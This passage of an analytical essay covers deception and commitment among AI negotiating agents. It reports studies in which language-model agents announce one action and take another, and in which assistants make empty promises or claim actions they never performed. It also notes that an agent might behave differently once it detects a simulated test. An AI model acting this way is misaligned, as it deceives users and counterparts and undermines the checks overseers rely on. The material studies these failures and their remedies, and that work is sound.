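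The agents also broke their announcements less often as they gained experience. Averaged over all the games and models, the rate fell from 70% in the first round to 44% in the last. The prompts did not give the number of rounds, so the agents could not plan a betrayal for the last one. Some models hardly changed, however, and in the volunteer's dilemma GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%.

Agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. It mostly stopped denying that it would order the expensive dish, but it kept ordering it, so it earned about 2.00 throughout.

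In the public-goods game, both GPT-5.2 and Claude at first broke nearly all their announcements but by the end kept over 90% of them. Their payoffs imply that by the last round GPT-5.2 was openly giving almost nothing, whereas Claude had gone from giving nothing to giving about two tokens per player.

### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents running one model into a group running another. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, and they earned 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcements.

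They explain these gaps by saying that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their data fit this explanation poorly. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they were not following each other's announcements. When a single Llama agent announced first among Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched its announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

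At least part of the loss has a simpler explanation. An agent that orders the cheap dish when everyone else orders the expensive one earns −1.8, compared with 2.0 for joining them. The payoffs suggest that the single Llama ordered the cheap dish in about a third of rounds among GPT-5.2 agents and about half of rounds among Claude agents. It is unclear why it did so.

The largest gap was in the El Farol game, although the paper describes the differences there as small. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 per round when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. The Llama agents broke 99% of their announcements by staying at home, so Claude, which ignored those announcements, could usually go to the bar alone.

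GPT-5.2 and Claude earned the same in the diner's dilemma because both always ordered the expensive dish. At first, both usually said they would order the cheap one. According to the paper, both announced their orders truthfully by the fourth round, but this depended on which model was in the majority. When a single GPT-5.2 agent announced first among four Claude agents, it was deceptive in 21% of rounds and the Claude agents were in 10%. With one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, the rates were 44% and 66%, which are too high for both models to have been honest after the third round.

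### Is a written plan good evidence of intention?

An agent's written plan is better evidence of its intentions than an explanation it gives afterwards, which may describe a choice it never made. In the repeated games, the agents wrote their plans before making their announcements. The plans usually predicted what the agents did, even when the agents had announced something else.

That match is less impressive than it seems, because the experimenters showed each agent its own plan again before it announced and before it acted. The agent may have been continuing text it had been given. But an intention is supposed to do roughly what the plan did here. A plan that an agent writes, rereads and acts on guides its conduct, whatever else is happening inside the model. Researchers could test how much the plan affects the agent's order by secretly changing "expensive" to "cheap" in the plan and checking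 whether the order changes too.

Shi and colleagues say that the plans are text generated by the model and may not reflect its underlying computation. They claim to measure only premeditation that the agents report. Their measure is also less ambiguous in the two-option games than in the others. With six options, an agent can plan one number, announce a second and play a third. The researchers say they do not count such cases as premeditated, but their published formula would include them.

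The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged deceit. Each agent had to state what action it planned to take and then, separately, what it would say in public. It was told to maximise its outcome and that its final choice was private. Nothing in the prompt recommended lying, but the separate questions made it clear that an agent could announce something other than its plan. The experiments therefore show what these models do when they have a selfish goal and a clear opportunity to deceive, but not how they would act for an owner who had also asked them to be honest.

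### How far announcement games resemble negotiation

The buyer's lie works because the supplier lowers its price in return. In an announcement game, no agent makes or accepts offers, and every agent knows the others' payoffs. The announcement is about a choice the agent makes moments later, rather than a year of orders. These games can test whether a model's words match its plan, but not whether it can find a lie that would persuade a particular supplier.

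Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied something closer to negotiation. Two agents share a limited stock of resources. Each has private projects that need particular combinations, for example three units of wood and two of stone for a reward of 50 points. The agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the stock of any resource, both get nothing for that round. Each agent also reasons in a private scratchpad, which researchers can compare with what it tells the other.

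Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games against themselves and each other. They asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when their goals conflicted most and 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible. Lack of ability does not explain these failures, because Yao and colleagues used only problems that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

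Agents did much better when they could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. When their goals conflicted most, talking raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible. Even when their goals were compatible, it raised the figure from 57% to 87%, because the agents still had to choose the same one of several good plans.

### Agreements lost without deceit

Yao and colleagues trace the remaining failures to four causes, none of which requires an intention to mislead:

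- The agents lacked a shared history.
- They clung to early proposals.
- They split resources equally when another division would have earned more.
- They lost track of what they had referred to or agreed on in earlier messages.

An agent that loses track of an agreement may buy more than it promised, which looks the same to its partner as a false promise. In Panzarasa and Jennings's terms, the agents have no joint commitment because they do not mutually believe in the same plan, but neither has pretended anything. The game also gives an agent little reason to lie about what it will buy. If its partner keeps to an agreement that uses up the stock, secretly buying more leaves both with nothing.

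Remembering earlier rounds sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Erasing one agent's memory after each round reduced how often pairs reached the best joint result, by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Qwen agents and 6.3 points for GPT-5 mini agents. But when the goals were fully compatible, Qwen agents that kept their memories often repeated the same purchases after a round they could have improved on. They did so in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory had been erased.

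### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the system that runs it could carry it out. They study an assistant talking to its user, not two agents bargaining, but a purchasing program could just as easily promise monthly orders it has no means of placing.

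In one test, models received 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and news of when a job had finished. Four small open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, had no tools and no information about when they would run. In 45.9% of their replies, they made an empty promise or claimed to have done something they had not. The rate ranged from about 35% to 60% across the four models.

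An automated checker produced these figures, and comparison with human judgements showed that it flagged too many replies. Correcting for its false alarms, but not for the failures it missed, still gives a rate of at least 31.5%. A more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4% of replies, though it also judged its own answers.

Even with a scheduler available, the small models still failed in 14.8% of replies. For 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, they never set the reminder they had promised. The 7.6% figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for details.

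Tang and colleagues compared three remedies. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

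Whether an empty promise misrepresents an intention depends on what the agent believes. A model that has no information about when it runs might intend to send the reminder and wrongly believe that it can. But after the experimenters told models without tools that they could not act between messages, 25.0% of replies still failed. Those cases look more like Lear's promise to Ford, because Lear was in a position to know that it would not deliver. Unlike Lear, the models won no contract by promising, and they may have failed to apply the information in the prompt.

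An empty promise is easier to detect than a lie because you don't need to know what the agent intended. If a purchasing program announces twelve monthly orders, its designers can check whether anything will make it run again next month. If nothing will, a supplier that has given the discount loses 10 on the single order, just as it would have if the program had lied.

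## What can make a stated intention credible?

A stated intention is credible if the listener can check it, or if the speaker would lose more than it gains by lying about it. Early standards for agent communication required agents to be sincere, but provided neither a way to check their stated intentions nor a penalty large enough to deter lying.

One such standard, the *Communicative Act Library Specification* from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), allows an agent to "inform" another of a claim only if the sender believes the claim and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. An agent that "agrees" to an action informs the other agent that it intends to perform the action once a stated condition holds. A buyer that agrees to a year of orders therefore sends a message with the content Int(buyer, twelve orders), and may do so only if it believes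 it has this intention.

An insincere buyer can send the same message as a sincere one. The two differ only in what they believe about their own plans, which the supplier can't observe. FIPA leaves it to the receiver to decide how far to trust the sender. A footnote excludes agents that prefer not to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, from the scope of the standard. The sincerity rule also applies only when the agent sends the message, so a buyer that later drops its plan and stays silent has not broken it.

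### Why messages cannot prove sincerity

Suppose two buyers send the supplier identical messages in January, but one plans twelve orders and the other plans one. FIPA's rule permits the announcement only from the buyer that plans twelve. A test based only on messages has to give both buyers the same result, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats the sincerity rule as a specification that the sender's program has to meet. To check an agent, the supplier would have to obtain its program and prove that it meets the specification. Even then, he wrote, nobody knew how to attribute to the program the kind of beliefs and intentions that FIPA describes. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, makes the same objection for markets where different people build the agents, because no uniform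 method can determine what such agents believe and intend.

Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, also see fundamental limits to defining messages by mental attitudes. They define messages by protocols instead, and use mental attitudes only to connect what an agent thinks of a message with how it responds. An observer can then check whether the buyer answered an offer with a permitted reply. This check would catch a buyer that breaks the rules of the conversation, but not one that follows them while planning to place only one order.

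### Promises as public commitments

In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh defines a promise as a social commitment, without referring to the agent's mind. A social commitment has a debtor who makes the promise, a creditor who receives it, a condition, and a result that the debtor has to bring about if the condition holds.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The buyer |
| Creditor | The supplier |
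| Condition | The supplier charges 80 per unit |
| Result | The buyer orders one unit every month for a year |

The buyer creates the commitment by making the promise, and the commitment falls due when the supplier charges 80. The buyer discharges it by placing all twelve orders and violates it if a month passes without an order. Before either happens, the buyer can cancel the commitment or delegate it to another buyer, and the supplier can release the buyer or assign the commitment to another supplier. If the buyer stops after January, the supplier can show the breach at the end of February without knowing what the buyer intended.

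Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises him a ride to the airport and does not show up. Even if the friend forgot or had an emergency, he has violated his commitment, whether or not anyone should blame him.

An agent can also have a commitment without a matching intention. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot intend to board all 120. Under axioms K and D, it cannot even intend to board each of them, because those intentions would combine into an impossible one. Some of the tickets would therefore count as insincere under a sincerity rule. Singh does not think the airline is deceiving anybody, since it may have good evidence that no more than 100 passengers will come. If more do come, it violates some commitments and pays compensation.

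In Singh's model, a buyer that lied about its plan has the same commitment as a sincere one. This reverses the earlier result from Panzarasa and Jennings's model, in which a supplier has no joint commitment with such a buyer. Singh also objects to making agreements depend on mutual belief, because a single doubt at the hundredth level of "she believes that he believes" would undo the agreement. Agents cannot create mutual belief by exchanging messages if there is no limit on how long the messages take to arrive.

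The supplier still has to obtain the right kind of promise, because convention determines which statements create commitments. Singh notes that a stockbroker who quotes a price is only reporting the last known price, whereas a merchant who quotes one is usually offering to sell. He also distinguishes practical commitments, which concern what the debtor will do, from dialectical ones, which assert that something is true. "We plan to order every month" is most naturally read as an assertion about the buyer's plan, and checking it would again require knowing what the buyer intends. "We will order every month, or pay the difference" concerns only orders and payments.

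### Loopholes and actions nobody can see

A commitment binds an agent only to its exact terms. If the buyer promised to order "as its needs require" in return for the volume price, it could order very little and still keep its promise.

De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues, in *Formalizing Commitment-Based Deals in Boolean Games*, allow such empty promises because they let agents see that a deal is possible. In their example, four nations each decide whether to disarm. Nation 1 tells nation 2 that it is open to any course of action if nation 2 disarms, which shows willingness but guarantees nothing. To confirm the deal, nation 1 has to promise specifically that it will disarm. A supplier that mistakes an expression of willingness for a confirmed promise gives its discount without any guarantee of something in return.

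An agent can also make promises that it cannot keep together. Nation 1 might promise nation 2 that it will disarm if nation 2 does, and promise nation 3 that it will stay armed if nation 3 does. If nation 2 disarms and nation 3 stays armed, nation 1 has to break one of its promises. De Clercq and colleagues call an agent's promises consistent if the agent can deliver all the results promised in any group of them whose conditions can hold together. The overbooking airline's promises are inconsistent, and so are those of a buyer that promises a year of orders to each of two suppliers but can afford to buy from only one.

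Checking an agent's promises two at a time can miss a conflict among them. Suppose an agent controls three on/off switches and promises each of three partners that a different pair of switches will be in opposite positions. It can keep any two of these promises but not all three, because at least two of the switches must match. Each partner may also see only the promise made to it.

Some promises concern things the creditor cannot observe. Singh imagines a music shop that promises to send the oldest cello string in its stock, which the customer could never verify. The buyer that agreed to order the component for as long as it needed it exploited the same weakness when it falsely reported that the need had ended. The seller could check a promise to order every month regardless of need, but such a promise exposes an honest buyer to more risk.

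Singh lets a debtor cancel its commitment at will, so the commitment is only as strong as the consequences imposed by the surrounding organisation, such as an online marketplace. The marketplace may excuse a merchant that cancels and refunds the customer after a tsunami destroys the factory, but it may expel one that cancels because it can now get a higher price.

### The penalty that removes the gain

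An intention can be credible without a penalty for breaking it if the agent would lose by dropping it. In *Intentions in Equilibrium*, Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge call a set of intentions stable if no agent would do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In their example, Alice and Bob each want one of two parking spaces. Parking is worth 100 to each, less 10 for using the easy space or 25 for using the awkward one. If Bob intends to take the easy space, Alice does best to intend to take the awkward one, and then neither has a reason to switch.

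Their definition assumes that each agent sees the others' intentions correctly, so it identifies which plans agents would keep, but not which announcements they should believe. The twelve-order plan is not stable for a buyer that needs one unit. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's truth-inducing protocols would change how the negotiation turns declarations into deals, while a penalty changes only what happens afterwards.

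A buyer that falsely announces twelve orders pays 80 instead of 100, so it gains 20. If it is certain to pay a penalty F for stopping after one order, its net gain is 20 − F. The buyer is therefore indifferent between lying and honestly announcing a single order when the penalty is 20, and prefers honesty when it is higher.

Now suppose that the buyer pays the penalty only with probability d. Its expected gain is

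20 − dF,

so the penalty has to exceed 20/d. This is 40 if the buyer has an even chance of paying and 200 if it has one chance in ten. The formula assumes a risk-neutral buyer, which cares only about its average result. A buyer that dislikes risk would need less deterring. The probability d has to cover more than detection. The supplier can easily count missing orders, but it may fail to prove that the excuse was false, or the buyer may disappear before it pays.

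With a high enough penalty, the announcement is no longer cheap talk. A buyer that needs one unit would rather pay 100 than announce twelve orders, while a buyer that expects to place all twelve loses nothing by announcing them. The announcement therefore passes the self-signalling test it failed before.

A penalty of 20 cancels the buyer's saving only if it stops after one order. A buyer that purchases three units at 80 has saved 60, so a flat penalty of 20 would still leave it with a gain of 40. The supplier could instead charge back the discount on every unit bought. It could also take the money as a deposit and return it after the twelfth order, so that it wouldn't have to collect a penalty later.

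### Deterring the buyer and compensating the supplier

A penalty can deter the buyer without helping the supplier, for example if a marketplace keeps the fine. If the money goes to the supplier, how much it needs depends on what the payment is supposed to restore:

- 10 covers its loss on the sale.
- 20 leaves it as well off as after an honest single order.
- 110 leaves it as well off as if the buyer had placed all twelve orders.

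If payment is certain, 20 is enough both to deter the buyer from lying and to compensate the other agent for the false plan, because the lie only moves 20 from one agent to the other. Deterrence and compensation require different amounts when payment is uncertain.

| Chance that the buyer pays | Penalty | Buyer's expected gain from lying | Supplier's average earnings from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
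| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 20 | 18 | −8 |
| 1/10 | 200 | 0 | 10 |

A payment of 20 compensates the supplier in the cases it can prove, but leaves the buyer with a reason to lie. A penalty of 20/d compensates the supplier on average, but the supplier receives far too much in some cases and nothing in others. A payment of 110, which covers the supplier's lost profit from the whole year, deters lying if the chance that the buyer has to pay is above 2/11, or about 18%.

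High penalties can cost honest buyers as much as liars. Suppose a liar pays a penalty of 200 in one case out of ten, and a sincere buyer has a one in ten chance of having to stop after its first order. If the sincere buyer always admits that it has stopped and pays the same penalty, both buyers expect to pay 20. Excusing genuine emergencies would help sincere buyers, but liars would then claim to have emergencies too.

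A penalty that deters lying may be too small to hold a sincere buyer to its plan. Suppose the buyer meant its promise in January and has since ordered twice. In March, a rival supplier offers the component for 75. Switching would save the buyer 5 on each of the ten remaining orders, or 50 in all, so it would pay a penalty of 20 and leave. A penalty of 100, equal to the supplier's profit on those ten orders, would keep the buyer from switching.

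### Reputation and patience

When the two agents expect to deal again, the loss of future business can replace a penalty. Suppose the buyer returns every year, and needs twelve units in some years and only one in others. If it ever breaks a promise to order twelve, every supplier finds out and refuses it the volume price from then on. Let g be the average amount an honest buyer saves per year by having access to the volume price. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much the buyer values a gain next year compared with the same gain now.

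In a year when it needs one unit, the buyer can lie and gain 20. It then loses g in every later year, and those losses are worth

δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good as lying if this is 20 or more, that is, if δ is at least 20/(20 + g).

If the buyer needs twelve units in one year out of twelve, and would otherwise pay 100 for each, the volume price saves it 240 in that year, or an average of 20 a year (g). The buyer then stays honest if δ is at least 1/2. If it needs twelve units every fourth year, g is 60 and the threshold falls to 1/4. A buyer that never needs twelve units gains nothing from the reputation, so it won't stay honest however patient it is.

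δ can also include the chance that there will be another year. A buyer that values next year's money at 90% of this year's, but has only a 50% chance of still being in business, has a δ of 0.45. That is below the threshold of 0.5 when g is 20. If suppliers learn of a lie only with probability d, the threshold rises to 20/(20 + dg), which is 2/3 when g is 20 and d is 0.5.

Reputation fails if everybody knows when the last deal will take place. The buyer then has nothing to lose by lying in the last year, so the supplier refuses the discount whatever happened before. This means the buyer gains nothing later by being honest in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Reputation also fails if a buyer can return under a new name, which is easy for a software agent. Suppliers can respond by refusing newcomers the discount until they have built up a record, but then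 honest newcomers are refused it too.

Diplomacy agents that broke contracts lost most of their advantage when other players punished them. But a reputation, like a commitment, usually reflects what an agent did rather than what it intended, so a buyer that changed its mind can lose its good reputation as easily as one that lied.

### When agents can read each other's programs

The supplier would not need to wait for missing orders if it could read the buyer's program in January. Wooldridge designed a language to make this kind of check possible. He replaced FIPA's beliefs and intentions with a definition of knowledge that applies to any program. Under this definition, an agent knows p if p is true whenever its program is at the same point with the same memory contents.

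In this language, an agent may commit to an action before some event only if it knows that it will perform the action before that event. A buyer could commit to twelve monthly orders if its program sets a counter to twelve and orders every month until the counter reaches zero, provided that nothing outside the program can stop the orders, but not if the program orders once and halts. Knowledge is stricter than intention because, under axiom T, whatever an agent knows is true. A buyer that sincerely plans twelve orders but might still change its mind therefore could not make the commitment.

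Inspection can help both sides. Suppose the first unit is worth 150 to the buyer and each of the other eleven is worth 79.

| Outcome | Buyer gains | Supplier earns |
|---|---|---|
| One order at 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Twelve orders at 80 | 59 | 100 |
| One order at 80 | 70 | −10 |

The buyer and the supplier both prefer twelve orders at 80 to one order at 100. But once the buyer has the discount, it would do better to stop after one order, and a supplier that foresees this charges 100. The owners could instead each submit a program that can read the other's before acting. The supplier's program charges 80 if the buyer's program matches, character for character, an approved program that places twelve orders at that price. Otherwise it charges 100. The buyer's owner does best by submitting the approved program, because it gains 59 that way and at most 50 with any other program. Game theorists call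 such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, since neither owner could do better by submitting a different one.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, because an extra space in the buyer's program would lose the buyer the discount. The supplier would rather know whether the program will place twelve orders, however it is written. No general method can determine that for every possible program, though the two sides could agree to use programs simple enough to analyse. A trained neural network is even harder to analyse, because the supplier could read all its numbers without finding a list of plans. The supplier could test the network in simulated sales, but the network might act differently in a real sale if it can detect the simulation.

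The supplier must also make sure that the program it read is the one that will run, and that the owner will not replace it in March. A third party that both sides trust could hold the program and run it for the year. Even then, an owner may object to inspection because it could reveal the highest price its agent would pay.

### Promises and threats as arguments

The buyer has described its plan to get a discount, but negotiators also announce what they will do if the other side accepts or refuses. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) treats such statements as arguments, which are messages meant to change what another agent intends. In one example, a robot on Mars asks another to dig for a mineral, and the other refuses. The first robot can threaten to break the other's antenna, or promise to help it move its equipment tomorrow if it digs today.

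The robot that hears the threat has to consider how much it needs its antenna and how credible the speaker is. In this model, agents may be untruthful, so the hearer evaluates a message before letting it change anything in its mind. These agents are therefore less gullible than the camera buyer that stored the seller's claims as facts. A threat works best against a goal that matters to the hearer. The speaker selects arguments using its picture of the hearer's goals, and corrects that picture when it sees how the hearer reacts.

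Credibility also depends on whether the speaker will still have a reason to carry out a threat or promise when the time comes. If the other robot refuses to dig, breaking its antenna takes effort and produces no mineral. Helping with its equipment after it has dug also takes effort and gains the speaker nothing more. In a single encounter between selfish robots, the hearer should therefore doubt both the threat and the promise. Kraus and colleagues note that agents that meet repeatedly can judge each other's credibility from past behaviour.

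That record will contain more evidence about promises than about threats. Once a promise has persuaded the hearer, the speaker has to keep it, and the hearer sees whether it does. The speaker never has to carry out a threat that works, so if its bluffs always work, the record won't show that they were bluffs.

Kraus and colleagues represent the threat "lend me your printer or I will break it" with an ordinary "if ... then", so their logic has the same difficulty with empty threats as that of Sakama and colleagues. Singh uses a stronger conditional for commitments, one closer to what people mean by a threat.

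Suppose the buyer needs one unit worth 150 to it and threatens to leave unless the price falls from 100 to 95. If it has no other supplier, it would lose the 50 it gains by paying 100, so a supplier that knows this can ignore the threat. If a rival has offered the unit for 95, the buyer loses nothing by leaving, and the supplier does better to match the offer and earn 5 than to lose the sale. The supplier can ask to see the rival's offer, which is easier to check than the buyer's intention. López allegedly exaggerated rival bids, which would have supported a threat with a false fact.

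Making the threat a formal commitment does not help much if only its target can complain. A creditor wants the debtor to keep a promise, but the threatened robot has no reason to demand a penalty when its antenna is left intact. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi would let the target refuse such a commitment before it came into force. Singh replies that the target can ignore the commitment or release the agent that made it.

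A commitment to somebody else can make a threat credible. In Singh's example, the president of an organisation commits herself to all its members to punish the treasurer if the treasurer embezzles money, and the other members will complain if she does not. The buyer could likewise sign a contract with a third party to pay 60 if it ever pays this supplier more than 95. It would then lose 10 by buying at a price of 100, so it would leave. The supplier has to see the contract before it sets the price. If the supplier still asks for more than 95, the buyer goes without the component and the supplier loses the sale.
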